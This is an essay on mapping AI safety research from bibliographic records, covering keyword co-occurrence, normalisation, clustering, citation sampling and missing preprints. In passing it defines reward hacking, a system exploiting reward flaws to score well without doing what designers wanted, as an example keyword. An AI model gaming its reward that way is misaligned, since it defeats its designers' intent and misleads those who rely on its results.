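# Mapping AI safety research from author keywords and highly cited papers, and the problem of preprints without keywords

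## What a map of a research field is made from

Bibliometrics is the study of research by counting the papers on a subject, the terms they share and the citations between them. One common product is a map of a field, a diagram that places related topics near each other. A foundation that funds AI safety (research that tries to keep AI systems from behaving in unintended and harmful ways) or a newcomer choosing a thesis subject may want to know which topics are growing and which ones hardly anybody works on. Neither has time to read several thousand papers, and if they asked experts, the answer would depend a good deal on which experts they asked.

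A map is meant to give a more impartial answer with less work. But its maker usually works from bibliographic records, a database's entries for each paper, rather than the papers themselves. The map can therefore show only what somebody put into the fields of those records.

### One paper's record

*On the Essence and Prospect* (2024) is a survey of alignment, the work of making AI models act in line with human intentions and values. It appeared in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a large general AI conference. The conference's page for the paper gives a title, the name and year of the proceedings, a page range, a DOI (a permanent identifier that helps databases recognise the same paper in different places), three keywords and an abstract. A full record in a citation database would add the authors' affiliations, the list of references and a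 running count of later papers that cite it.

Different maps use different parts of a paper's record. A person or a program can search and sort titles and abstracts. References link a paper to earlier work, so a program can group papers with many of these links into a citation cluster. Citation counts let an analyst pick out highly cited papers, those above a chosen cut-off such as the top 1% of their field and year. What has become the standard method uses keywords. Analysts count how often two keywords appear on the same paper (their co-occurrence) and treat the frequent and closely linked ones as "hotspots", the active or growing topics.

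The survey's three keywords are "AI Ethics, Trust, Fairness: ETF: Values", "Natural Language Processing: NLP: Language models" and "Natural Language Processing: NLP: Language generation". These are the conference's own subject categories, codes included. The paper's title contains the word "alignment", but its keywords include neither "alignment" nor "safety". A co-occurrence map would therefore place the paper under values and language generation, and a search of the keyword field for "AI alignment" would miss it. The keywords aren't wrong, but the conference presumably uses these categories to help find reviewers, not to describe a research field to outsiders.

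### Three things called a keyword

Elsevier, which runs the database Scopus, defines author keywords in its help page *How do Author keywords and Indexed keywords work?* as terms that the author chose to best reflect the document's content. However, Lardera and Hjørland's (2021) encyclopedia article *Keyword* notes that some journals print no author keywords, some have editors supply them, and some make authors choose from a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of approved terms. An old, undated essay by Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, said that only about 25% of published articles had author keywords. That figure is out of date because many more journals now ask for them.

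Index keywords come from the database. For Scopus, Elsevier matches them to thesauri that it owns or licenses, so that synonyms, plurals and variant spellings end up under one heading. This helps with counting, because "language model" and "language models" would otherwise be separate dots on a map. But index terms can be inconsistent or incomplete, and *Tip #50* (2024), a post on a blog of search advice, warns that this may add a lot of noise to a search in a database as big as Scopus. Scopus has separate search codes, AUTHKEY for author keywords and INDEXTERMS for controlled terms, so an analyst can search either kind alone.

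Keeping author keywords and index keywords apart after the search takes some care. In *Author Keyword and Indexed Keyword in Parsing Scopus RIS format*, Quentin asked the makers of CorText, a text-analysis platform, why one of Scopus's two download formats gave one keyword field and the other gave two. A staff member replied that, as far as they knew, Scopus leaves index keywords out of the single-field format. Two analysts who run the same search but download different formats could therefore count different keywords.

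Web of Science has a third kind of keyword, Keywords Plus, which neither an author nor an indexer chooses. A program derives these keywords from the titles of the papers an article cites, on the reasoning that those titles indicate the article's subject. Garfield and Sher (1993) describe the procedure in *KeyWords Plus Algorithmic Derivative Indexing*, written when an article had about 20 references on average. The program counts the words and phrases in the cited titles, ranks the best candidates of one, two and three words, and stores up to 99 of them. The product described in 1993 displayed up to ten.

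Garfield and Sher also compared searches of titles, Keywords Plus and author keywords. Where the title search found 100 relevant articles, the Keywords Plus search found 102, including 58 that the title search had missed. The author keyword search found 38, including 18 that the title search had missed, but Keywords Plus had already found 13 of those 18. The comparison comes from the company that sold Keywords Plus, and they called the results preliminary. Author keywords may have done poorly partly because so many articles had none at the time. The comparison also measures how well terms retrieve papers, which is not quite the same as how well they describe a field.

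The program took titles only from articles that the company had itself processed in the previous 20 years, which is a particular weakness for mapping AI safety. If Clarivate still works this way, a reference to a preprint or web page outside its files adds nothing, and a paper that cites mostly preprints gets its Keywords Plus from its remaining references. Garfield and Sher mention another gap. For example, the first article on a new drug cannot inherit the drug's name, because no earlier title contains it.

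### Where the records are

Scopus is a selective index, built mainly from journals, books and conference proceedings. According to Elsevier's *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*, by February 2026 it covered more than 100 million records from such sources, plus more than 2 million preprints, which are papers posted publicly, usually before or without peer review. Web of Science is similarly selective. According to a Clarivate user guide (2021), its topic search covers the title, abstract, author keywords and Keywords Plus together, so it can return a paper that never uses the search term but cites others that do.

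Google Scholar is a search engine for scholarly writing on the web, including theses and reports that selective indexes leave out. It has no keyword field and no official bulk download, so it is better for finding papers than for mapping a field. Its breadth makes a large difference to citation figures. For example, the biographical note in Lardera and Hjørland gives Hjørland an h-index of 50 in Google Scholar (50 publications with at least 50 citations each) and 29 in Web of Science, though this is only one scholar in one field.

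OpenAlex is a free and open catalogue of research. It lists where versions of each work are available, including publishers' sites, repositories and preprint servers, so an analyst can follow a paper from preprint to publication. arXiv is the preprint server where machine-learning researchers post much of their work. Its short record for each paper has no keyword field. OpenReview is the platform where several of the largest machine-learning conferences collect submissions and publish peer reviews. Its submission forms often include a keyword field, but the keywords may not be copied into other databases with the paper.

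### Where AI safety work appears, and what counts as AI safety

No selective index covers all the places where AI safety research appears. Some is published in journals, and a good deal more at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Much of it appears first, or only, as preprints. AI companies publish safety evaluations and technical reports on their own websites, and researchers debate ideas on public forums such as LessWrong, where a long post may serve the same purpose as a paper.

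Reviews of AI safety research differ in which sources they include. The survey *AI Alignment* relies mainly on academic references but also includes some forum posts, according to its announcement on LessWrong. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed only peer-reviewed papers, 383 of them, published up to November 1, 2023, as Kasirzadeh recounts in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* in Tech Policy Press. Both choices are defensible. Including forum posts brings in arguments that never reached a journal. Limiting a review to peer-reviewed papers leaves out some of the newest work, but other researchers have vetted every paper it covers.

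AI safety has no agreed definition. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses the term mainly for technical research on unintended behaviour and excludes legal, political and social research. But CSET also calls the term "a fuzzy catch-all" and lists half a dozen related ones, including trustworthy, responsible and beneficial AI. Kasirzadeh objects to equating AI safety with preventing human extinction. She argues that this sidelines the engineers who are already repairing today's brittle systems, and may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. Brookings' *A new writing series* (2025) introduced commentaries on how countries outside the West are defining AI safety and questioning Western definitions.

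A mapmaker has to settle these disputes by choosing search terms. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* describes one way to do this. The analysts started with three documents that summarised progress in the field and the papers cited in them. They chose three areas (robustness, interpretability and reward learning), collected the terms researchers use for each, and dropped those too broad to be useful. They kept "adversarial inputs" and "unsafe exploration" but dropped "distributional shift", which means that a system meets data unlike its training data, although the description of robustness research they were working from names all three. The term was too broad because researchers throughout machine learning write about distributional shift. But some papers on it are safety research by anyone's definition, and the search misses those that contain no other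 search term.

### Three positions

One position is to keep the standard method, in which the analyst takes the records that have author keywords, counts which keywords occur together, and identifies topics and trends from the counts. Authors know what their papers are about, the method takes little effort, and anyone with access to the same database can repeat it. Missing keywords need not matter much if the papers that have them resemble the papers that lack them. The exact kind of keyword may not matter much either. Lardera and Hjørland report that Zhang and colleagues (2016) compared author keywords with Keywords Plus and found the two equally effective for studying the structure of a scientific field, though Keywords Plus described individual articles less completely.

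A second approach is to keep using keyword maps but supply the missing keywords. OpenAlex now does this at scale. Its *Keywords* explains that a small language model reads each work's title, abstract and venue and writes the keywords that a careful indexer would. About 419 million works have at least one keyword, and about 11% have none because their records don't indicate the subject. On 400 random works, a separate AI model judged 91% of the keywords accurate, against 44% for the previous system. The test covered research in general, so it doesn't show how accurate the keywords are in a small field with unsettled terms.

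The third position groups papers without using author keywords. CSET clusters papers by citation in a corpus that merges Web of Science with arXiv and several other collections, so it can place a preprint that has no keywords. Alternatively, a language model can sort papers into topics from their titles and abstracts. Citation clustering needs references, however, and a classifier needs text. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) mentions 413 million works prepared for search by meaning, 197 million of them by title alone. Abstracts may also become harder to get. *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata* (Webster, 2026) relays a report that Elsevier and Springer Nature are substantially reducing the abstract information they give to open repositories. This would affect models that write keywords from abstracts as much as models that sort papers.

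### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that could be checked, such as whether papers without keywords cover the same topics as papers with them. If they do, leaving out the papers without keywords mainly reduces the sample size, and the standard method still works. If keywords are absent more often from, say, preprints on the newest technical problems, then the data are missing not at random, because their absence depends on what the analyst wants to measure. Collecting more records of the same sort would not correct that bias.

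The positions also differ on how to interpret changes over time. A trend map treats a rising keyword as a rising topic, but researchers may have renamed an old topic or begun to use an old word for something new. Supplied keywords can also lag behind new topics, because OpenAlex adds a keyword to its vocabulary only once it describes at least 100 works, and a young topic in a field the size of AI safety could take a while to reach that number.

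One way to test whether a program can reconstruct missing keywords is to hide the keywords that authors chose and see whether it produces the same ones. But Lardera and Hjørland argue that a document has no single correct set of keywords, only sets that serve some purposes better than others. If they are right, a program could fail to match the authors' keywords and still produce a better map for a funder. A perfect match could also reproduce the conference categories that kept an alignment survey out of searches for alignment.

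## The case for author keywords: how co-occurrence identifies hotspots

The standard method, co-word analysis, comes from a group of sociologists in 1980s Paris who wanted to know how scientists win support for their ideas. Callon, Courtial and colleagues (1983) introduced it in *From translations to problematic networks*. They argued that scientific writing, as well as conveying information, has to convince readers that its subject deserves their interest. An author does this partly by linking words that already stand for separate networks of interest, so that the people in those networks come to see a common problem.

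A paper might list the keywords "reinforcement learning" and "reward hacking". Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding it for good results. Reward hacking occurs when the system exploits flaws in the reward to score well without doing what its designers wanted. An author who lists both keywords tells reinforcement learning researchers that reward hacking is their problem too. If many authors list both, an analyst can detect the link by counting how often the keywords appear together, without reading the papers. Callon and colleagues tried this on 172 articles.

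Rip and Courtial (1984), in *Co-word Maps of Biotechnology*, applied the idea to ten years of a biotechnology journal. In their account, authors use "signal-words" to draw readers into a "funnel of interest", which only works with words the field already accepts. They also denied that a document has one "true" message that a perfect summary would capture. On this view, a co-word map shows the connections researchers make in public, which may differ from how the concepts are related.

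Most keyword maps can rely on a less ambitious theory, which He (1999) quotes from Whittaker (1989) in *Knowledge Discovery Through Co-Word Analysis*. According to this theory, authors choose their technical terms carefully, and when they use two terms in one article, they see or propose some non-trivial relation between them. If enough different authors see the same relation, it probably matters in that field.

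### From a search to a list of keywords

Analysts usually do the calculations with a program. The most popular is VOSviewer, a free tool from Leiden University. *Demonstration the Importance of Pre‐processing the Text Fields of Bibliometric Records* (2025), a preprint about research on petroleum reservoirs, counted 15,526 works in one open database that mentioned VOSviewer between 2020 and early January 2025, compared with 8,105 for CiteSpace and 3,122 for Bibliometrix.

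The analyst begins with a query. For example, Bernardelli and Giudici (2025), in *AI Risk Management*, searched Scopus for "AI risk" or "Artificial Intelligence risk" in titles and keywords. They kept English-language documents in selected subject areas, which left 129 documents with 432 author keywords. A paper without keywords could enter this collection only through its title.

Next, the analyst exports the records. The *VOSviewer Manual* (Van Eck and Waltman, 2020) listed limits of 2,000 documents per file from Scopus and 500 from Web of Science, so a larger study had to combine several files. The newest version of VOSviewer, from June 2026, can also make keyword maps from OpenAlex data, according to the program's website. However, OpenAlex now generates its keywords with a language model, so these maps no longer show which keywords authors chose.

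The metadata field behind a map is easy to misidentify. The online textbook chapter *Co-word and Keyword Co-occurrence* describes its worked example as using author keywords, but the code retrieves the topics that OpenAlex assigns. The resulting clusters have labels such as "social sciences" and "computer science", which few authors would pick as keywords for a paper.

The analyst then merges synonyms and spelling variants, which VOSviewer can do using a thesaurus file that lists labels and their replacements. In the petroleum preprint, 8,051 Scopus records had 16,102 distinct author keywords, and this cleaning reduced them to 15,215 by merging plurals, hyphenated forms and 80 common abbreviations. "NMR" had 74 occurrences and "nuclear magnetic resonance" had 69. Merged with other variants, they had 156 and overtook "shale oil" as the most frequent keyword in the cluster. The cleaning still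 missed some variants, such as "waterflooding" and "water flooding".

Merging spelling variants is mostly routine, but merging near-synonyms takes judgement. Bernardelli and Giudici combined "AI Act" with "EU AI Act" but kept "risk management" apart from "AI risk management", because they thought the second was a narrower idea. Anyone mapping AI safety would face the same choice with "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which many researchers use for roughly the same thing.

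### The minimum number of occurrences

Most keywords are rare. In the petroleum study, only 966 of the 16,102 uncleaned keywords (about 6%) occurred five or more times. A map of all 16,102 would be unreadable, so the analyst sets a minimum number of occurrences and the program drops every keyword below it. *Co-word and Keyword Co-occurrence* suggests starting at five papers. VOSviewer's default is ten for terms it extracts from titles and abstracts.

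Suppose a search finds 200 papers on AI safety from the past six years, 40 of them from the latest year. The keyword "inverse reinforcement learning" (working out an agent's goals from its behaviour) appears on two papers every year, 12 in all. "Chain-of-thought monitoring" (checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour) appears on eight papers, all from the latest year. If a keyword must appear on at least five papers to be mapped, both are on the map. Raising the minimum to ten keeps inverse reinforcement learning but removes chain-of-thought monitoring, the subject of a fifth of the latest year's papers.

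A minimum number of occurrences can exclude new topics because it applies to the total for the whole period, and a new topic has had less time to accumulate papers. Missing keywords make this worse. A topic with 16 papers falls below a threshold of ten if half of them have no keywords. An analyst looking for new topics should therefore use a low threshold, or a separate one for recent years.

Studies often cut the list of keywords a second time. The petroleum study mapped only the 400 keywords with the strongest links overall, out of the 966 that passed the threshold. A new keyword with few links so far can pass the threshold but still be left off the map.

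### Counting pairs

The program builds a co-occurrence matrix, a table with the same keywords along the top and down the side. Each cell holds the number of papers that list both keywords. If 16 papers list both "reinforcement learning" and "reward hacking", their cell contains 16.

Papers with many keywords add far more pairs to this table than papers with few. *How do Author-Selected Keywords Function Semantically in Scientific Manuscripts?* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) found an average of 4.78 author keywords in 693 articles from the *Journal of Informetrics*, with a range from one to 13. A paper with n keywords produces n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a paper with three keywords adds three pairs and one with 13 adds 78. VOSviewer counts every pair fully by default, but it also offers fractional counting, which gives each link less weight when a paper has many keywords.

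A paper with only one keyword counts towards that keyword's total but adds nothing to the table of pairs. Such papers may be common. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2018) examined six research fields in *How many keywords do authors assign to research articles* and found that a large portion of papers had no author keyword or only one.

### Observed over expected co-occurrence

Raw counts of pairs are misleading because common keywords appear alongside everything. Van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?*, call this the size effect. Their remedy is the association strength, which compares the observed number of co-occurrences with the number that chance would produce. If keyword i is on s_i of N papers and keyword j is on s_j of them, and the two are unrelated, about s_i × s_j / N papers should have both. Dividing the observed number, c_ij, by this expected number gives

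association strength = N × c_ij / (s_i × s_j).

A ratio above 1 means the keywords appear together more often than they would by chance, and a ratio below 1 means less often. Rip and Courtial used the same formula in 1984 under the name "proximity index". They thought the links it emphasised might point to new developments or minor areas of research.

Suppose that 80 of the 200 papers in the collection have the keyword "reinforcement learning", 20 have "reward hacking", and 16 have both. By chance, we would expect 80 × 20 / 200 = 8 papers to have both, so the ratio of observed to expected papers is 2. Now suppose that 150 papers have "AI safety", and 60 of these also have "reinforcement learning". The expected number is 150 × 80 / 200 = 60, so the ratio is 1.

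| Pair | Papers with each | Papers with both | Expected | Association strength | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning, reward hacking | 80 and 20 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 0.40 |
| AI safety, reinforcement learning | 150 and 80 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0.55 |

The second pair's raw count is almost four times the first's, but its keywords appear together no more often than chance would predict. Three quarters of all the papers have the keyword "AI safety", and so do three quarters of the reinforcement learning papers. By contrast, 80% of the reward hacking papers are about reinforcement learning, compared with 40% of the whole collection. Search terms are especially likely to inflate raw counts, because the search selects papers that contain them. Bernardelli and Giudici removed their search terms before drawing a word cloud.

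The last column shows another popular measure, the cosine, which divides the number of shared papers by the square root of s_i × s_j. It ranks the two pairs in the opposite order. Van Eck and Waltman argue that the cosine measures how much two sets of papers overlap, and so does not properly correct for size. In their test on 332 terms from computational intelligence, a term's frequency correlated at 0.84 with its average cosine and at −0.07 with its average association strength.

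Not everyone prefers the association strength. Zhou and Leydesdorff (2015), in *The Normalization of Occurrence and Co-occurrence Matrices in Bibliometrics using Cosine Similarities*, recommend the Ochiai coefficient for co-occurrence tables. It has the same formula as the cosine in the table above. They object to taking the cosine between whole rows of a co-occurrence table, because this normalises the data twice and exaggerates the similarities. Supporters of both measures agree that analysts shouldn't map raw counts.

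Association strength can be misleadingly high for rare keywords. If two keywords each appear on five of the 200 papers, the expected number of shared papers is 5 × 5 / 200 = 0.125. A single paper that lists both therefore gives a ratio of 8, four times the ratio for reinforcement learning and reward hacking, because of one author's choice. A higher threshold makes such accidents less likely, but it also removes new topics. I don't think any single setting avoids both problems.

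VOSviewer's figures will differ somewhat from these. Waltman, van Eck and Noyons (2010), in *A unified approach to mapping and clustering of bibliometric networks*, define the association strength using each keyword's total number of links instead of its number of papers. The logic is the same, but keywords from papers with long keyword lists have more links in total.

### From ratios to a map

VOSviewer places the keywords by treating them as objects that attract and repel each other. Every keyword pushes every other away, and a higher association strength means a stronger pull. In the version that Waltman and colleagues published, the program looks for the positions that minimise

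V = Σ s_ij × d_ij² − Σ d_ij,

where s_ij is now the association strength of a pair, d_ij is the distance between them, and each sum runs over all pairs. The first part penalises distance between related keywords. The second part rewards distance between any two keywords, which stops them from all collapsing onto one point.

If there were only two keywords, the best distance between them would be 1/(2s), where s is their association strength. A pair with a strength of 2 would be 0.25 apart, and a pair with a strength of 1 would be 0.5 apart. With hundreds of keywords, a flat map cannot give every pair its ideal distance, so closeness on the map is only an approximate guide to how related two keywords are. The directions mean nothing, since the user can rotate or flip the map freely. *A comparison of two techniques for bibliometric mapping* (2010) found that this layout represented the data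 better than multidimensional scaling, an older technique, although the layout's own developers did the evaluation.

The program then uses the same function to sort the keywords into clusters, which appear on the map as colours. The distance between two keywords is now zero if they share a cluster and 1/γ if they don't, where γ is a number called the resolution. Splitting up a pair with association strength s changes V by s/γ² − 1/γ, which is an improvement (a lower V) only if s is less than γ. At a resolution of 1, splitting a pair with a strength of 2 raises V, while splitting a pair with a strength of 1 makes no difference. At a resolution of 2, splitting the first pair makes no difference and splitting the second lowers V. The program adds up these effects over all pairs, and a higher resolution produces more and smaller clusters.

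Each keyword can belong to only one cluster, so "reinforcement learning" might be grouped with reward hacking or with robotics, even if researchers in both areas use it often. The analyst can set a minimum cluster size, and VOSviewer will either merge smaller clusters into larger ones or leave their keywords without a cluster. The petroleum study used a minimum of 50 keywords and got five clusters. That is fine for an overview, but a new topic with six keywords of its own could not appear as a cluster.

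Some studies then compare the clusters on a "strategic diagram" with two axes, density (how strongly the keywords within a cluster are linked) and centrality (how strongly the cluster is linked to other clusters). Analysts often read a cluster with high centrality and low density as a topic that matters to the whole field but is still developing. This is a reasonable guess, but the cluster could also just be a group of vague keywords that appear alongside almost any topic.

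### How a keyword becomes a hotspot

Nothing so far involves time except the dates of the search. Some authors nevertheless call any large or crowded part of a map a hotspot. VOSviewer's density view encourages this, because it colours an area yellow when many frequent keywords lie close together. Such an area may have been heavily researched for decades without growing.

VOSviewer can colour each keyword by the average publication year of its papers. *Creating an overview of topics*, a library tutorial, recommends this view for seeing which research is "hot". But the average hides how a keyword's papers are spread over time. A keyword with five papers in 2018 and five in 2026 has an average year of 2022, and so does a keyword with ten papers in 2022 and none since. They have the same colour, although interest in the first may be returning and interest in the second may have ended. A long-established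 topic that has recently doubled in size can also look old, because its early papers pull the average down.

Burst detection handles this better because it uses the sequence of years. VOSviewer doesn't offer it, so analysts often turn to CiteSpace. The usual algorithm, which Jon Kleinberg published in 2002, assumes that a keyword has a normal rate and one or more higher rates. It then finds the periods when a higher rate fits the data better, and penalizes each switch upwards so that small fluctuations don't count.

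Suppose a keyword normally appears on 2% of papers, and one year it appears on five papers out of 50. At the normal rate, the chance of exactly five is about 0.3%. At double the rate, it is about 3.5%, or 13 times as high. The algorithm reports a burst if this improvement in fit outweighs the penalty, which the analyst can adjust. Because the calculation uses shares of papers, a keyword doesn't burst merely because the whole field is growing, but it can burst because researchers have adopted a new name for an old topic.

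### Why use the authors' own keywords

These calculations don't require author keywords. An analyst could also use index keywords or words from titles and abstracts, and the early co-word studies relied heavily on terms that indexers had assigned. Defenders of author keywords say that authors know best what their papers are about. The review by He of the early work supports them, calling the "indexer effect" a serious problem with the method. Indexers worked from outdated vocabularies, tended to describe new research in conventional terms, and added their keywords after a delay. When Law and Whittaker (1992) asked experts to check one database's keywords, most comments were positive, but some experts complained that keywords were too general, omitted something specific, or put the emphasis in the wrong place.

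Authors can use a new term on the day they invent it, which is an advantage in a field that changes as fast as AI safety. But they don't necessarily choose keywords with mapping in mind. Lu and colleagues had doctoral students label the role of each keyword in its paper. Keywords most often named the topic, followed by the method, the object of study, the research area and the data. A co-occurrence count doesn't distinguish between these roles. "Reinforcement learning" may be the topic of one paper and the training method in another, so growth in a keyword's use can reflect the popularity of a method rather than interest in a topic.

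Defenders also say that keywords are short and much cleaner than running text. *Network Visualization of ChatGPT Research* (Kirtania, 2023) covers both for the same 577 publications. The titles and abstracts yielded 6,908 terms, and the most frequent after "chatgpt" were "question", "study", "model" and "use". The most frequent author keywords included "machine learning", "ethics", "publishing" and "medical education". A reader learns much more from the keywords, although they aren't perfectly clean, with separate entries for "artificial intelligence" and "ai".

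To filter out generic words, VOSviewer scores each term's relevance and by default drops the lowest-scoring 40%. But in Kirtania's data, "large language model" scored 0.10 and "study" scored 0.13, so the filter would have removed the useful term first. The score favours terms concentrated in a specific part of the collection, and nearly every paper on ChatGPT mentions language models. The later discussion of supplying missing keywords covers more careful extraction methods, which may do better.

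Author keywords may also contain information that abstracts lack. In the petroleum study, only 59% of the distinct author keywords appeared in their original spelling in any of the abstracts. Some of the other 41% must appear in variant spellings, so that figure overstates how many keywords the abstracts lack. But an analyst who works only from abstracts would probably miss some terms that authors thought important.

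The evidence against Keywords Plus is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that it maps a field's structure as well as author keywords do. If that holds generally, a funder who wants a rough picture of a field can use either. For AI safety, author keywords are still preferable where they exist, because Keywords Plus may miss cited preprints.

Keyword maps are also cheaper than the traditional alternative of asking experts. Law and Whittaker's complaints, which He repeats, are that a large survey is expensive, a small one may be unrepresentative, and somebody has to reconcile the answers. One person with database access can make a keyword map in a few days, and a second person can repeat it from the same records if the first has published the query, the date, the thesaurus and the settings.

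Finally, defenders point to the quality control of a curated database. Bernardelli and Giudici chose Scopus for its curated coverage and structured records, and preferred it to Web of Science because it includes more conference proceedings. Curation keeps out a good deal of junk, but it screens journals and conferences and doesn't ensure that each paper has good keywords, or any. In the petroleum study, 1,470 of the 8,051 Scopus records (18%) had no author keywords, and those were all journal articles.

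Rip and Courtial recommended co-word analysis partly because it works where researchers cite irregularly or not at all, and could even cover reports and internal documents. AI safety, with its company reports and forum posts, seems to be such a field. But their method could include these documents because an analyst would read each one and assign the keywords. A study that uses only the author keywords in Scopus avoids that work but loses the broader coverage.

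### Can the analyst get any map they like?

The analyst must choose which synonyms to merge, the threshold, the normalisation and the resolution, so the clusters may reflect these choices more than the field. Waltman and colleagues report trying several resolutions for their demonstration map of 1,242 information science publications. They chose a resolution of 2, which produced 25 clusters, because it gave a satisfactory level of detail. Their manual advises users to choose a resolution in the same way.

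Defenders reply that an analyst can report the settings and vary them. VOSviewer starts its search for the best layout from random positions, but anyone who uses the same data and random seed should get the same map. Rip and Courtial found that the overall pattern of links was often stable over a range of thresholds, since the weaker links mostly appeared inside existing groups. In the petroleum study, cleaning the keywords left the number of clusters at five and most of the leading terms in place, but "heavy oil", one of the most frequent keywords, moved to a different cluster. So the broad outline of a map may be fairly robust even if individual keywords change position.

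I find this reply mostly convincing, as long as analysts follow it. Publishing one map with its settings lets others repeat it but doesn't show whether a different threshold would have changed the conclusions. It would be better to run the map at thresholds of 5 and 10 and at two or three resolutions, and call something a hotspot only if it appears in most of the resulting maps. A new topic that appears only at the lower threshold should go on a separate list, and somebody should read the papers behind it.

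Reading the documents can also explain sudden changes in a map. He recounts how Callon, in a study of patents, noticed that "enzyme" was central to the 1980 map but missing from the 1981 map. Callon looked more closely and found that a small number of patents had introduced new interests and rearranged the existing links.

Papers without keywords add no pairs to the table at any threshold or resolution, so a map can remain stable when these settings change and still leave out those papers.

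## The case for highly cited papers, and how it holds up for AI safety

Researchers can cite a paper whether or not it has keywords, so an analyst who selects papers by citation count can include ones that a keyword co-occurrence map leaves out. The resulting list is also short enough to read. But the method requires the database to include each paper and match later papers' references to it, and databases often do neither for preprints.

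### Ways to sample by citation

The simplest way to sample highly cited papers is to take a fixed number of the most cited. *Exploring the frontiers of artificial intelligence* (Pebriana, Setiadi and colleagues, 2025) searched Scopus for "artificial intelligence" papers published in 2023 and analysed the 50 most cited, which averaged 74 citations each. The data was downloaded in January 2024, when papers from the previous January had had a year to collect citations and papers from December a few weeks. A sample this small can also produce odd results. Two of the 50 papers listed ChatGPT as an author, which was enough to tie it with three people as the most productive author, and the study took this as a sign of AI's growing role in writing research.

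A top percentile avoids comparing old papers with new ones. The analyst sorts papers by field and year and takes, say, the most-cited 1% or 10% of each group. A related measure, the field-and-year normalised score, divides a paper's citations by the average for its group:

normalised score = c / m(f, t),

where c is the paper's citation count and m(f, t) is the mean count for all papers in field f from year t. Suppose that papers in a field average 40 citations if they date from 2018 and 5 if they date from 2025. A 2018 paper with 80 citations scores 2 and a 2025 paper with 20 citations scores 4, so the newer paper ranks higher. One extremely popular paper can raise the mean and lower everybody else's score, a problem that percentiles mostly avoid. Some analysts of preprints use a z-score instead, (c − m)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the counts in the group. Preprints have exact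 posting dates, so the group can be as narrow as a single week.

Citations per year is a cruder correction that needs no data on other papers. The analyst divides a paper's citation count by the number of calendar years since publication, including the year it was published. A 2021 paper with 104 citations in 2025 gets 104 / 5 = 20.8. Because the method ignores months, papers from January 2024 and December 2024 would both count as two years old in June 2025, although the January paper has been out for about three times as long.

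Snowballing starts from a few influential "seed" papers, then follows their references to earlier work and their citations to later work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used it in their review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, to find important papers that had not been peer reviewed. Their 11 seed papers led to 117 candidates, compared with 2,666 from searches of Web of Science and Scopus. Snowballing can find a paper whatever its wording, but it will probably miss research communities with few citation links to the seed papers, so the choice of seeds matters a great deal.

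### Why use citations at all

Authors choose keywords before anyone else has used the paper. Citations come later, from researchers who had some reason to mention it, so they provide a rough record of the results, methods and arguments that other people built on. Citations can also connect work that keywords separate. If a method spreads under several names, the papers that use it may share no keywords but still cite the same original source.

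A small sample also lets the analyst read every paper in full and distinguish its topic from its method, which is not possible with a keyword count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did this for all 383 papers in their review and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which few people outside the field would have guessed from public debate about AI safety.

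The usual objection to citation counts is that researchers cite papers for many reasons, including politeness and disagreement. *Detecting incoherent citation data among three bibliometric platforms* (Rodrigues, Lopes and Batista, 2025) also summarises work by Teplitskiy and colleagues, who found that papers with more citations attract more readers, which brings them more citations. A count therefore partly measures visibility. That may not matter to a newcomer who wants to know what everyone else has read, but it matters a lot to a funder looking for neglected topics, because the method selects the papers that have received the most attention.

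### A most-cited list for AI safety

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) covers 608 Scopus records that matched "AI safety" or "safe AI" in June 2025. The 20 most-cited papers make up 3% of the records but have 1,313 of the 3,971 citations, about a third. (The study's text also gives a total of 6,071, but the reported average of 6.53 citations per paper fits the lower figure.) This concentration is part of the appeal of a short list of highly cited papers.

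The most cited of the 20 papers, with 104 citations, is a 2021 proposal for independent audits of AI systems. It ranks fourth by citations per year.

| Paper | Year | Citations | Rank | Citations per year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of AI | 2021 | 104 | 1 | 20.80 | 4 |
| AI threats to human health and existence | 2023 | 97 | 2 | 32.33 | 2 |
| Survey of out-of-distribution detection | 2024 | 95 | 3 | 47.50 | 1 |
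| Chatbots in clinical use | 2023 | 92 | 4 | 30.67 | 3 |
| The rhetoric and risks of an AI race | 2018 | 80 | 5 | 10.00 | 15 |
| Battery state estimation for aircraft | 2023 | 50 | 15 | 16.67 | 6 |
| TrafficGen, a traffic-scenario generator | 2023 | 46 | 20 | 15.33 | 7 |

The correction for age also promotes two papers that arguably don't belong on the list. TrafficGen, which generates traffic for simulations, might count as safety research for self-driving cars under a broad definition. The battery review is harder to justify including. Another paper on the list presents a "Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI", and may have matched the query only because of the abbreviation SAFE-AI.

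Reordering these 20 papers understates the effect of age, because only papers with high citation totals made the list. Azmi and colleagues report that 12 of the 608 papers had at least 20 citations per year, but only four of those 12 are among the top 20. The other eight must date from 2024 or 2025, because an older paper with that rate would have at least 60 citations, enough to make the list. The paper on audits could therefore rank anywhere from fourth to twelfth in the whole collection by citations per year.

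Self-citation is another complication. Roman Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote three of the top 20 papers and is also the most prolific author in the collection, with 25 publications. Azmi and colleagues acknowledge that their counts include self-citations, so readers can't tell how many of these papers' citations come from their own authors.

### Five missing papers

Some of the best-known papers in AI safety are missing from the top 20. One is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five practical research problems, including how to avoid reward hacking. Google Scholar, whose counts run high, lists more than 3,600 citations to it. Even a tenth of that would be more than three times the 104 citations of the top-ranked paper.

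This paper's title contains "AI safety", so the query would have found it if the database had included it. Google's research site lists the paper only as an arXiv preprint, and Elsevier's help page *What are preprints?* explains that Scopus includes preprints only from 2017 onwards. Scopus also doesn't capture citations to or from preprints. Azmi and colleagues mention "Amodei et al., 2016" in their text but leave it out of their reference list, so a database that relies on reference lists would miss that citation too.

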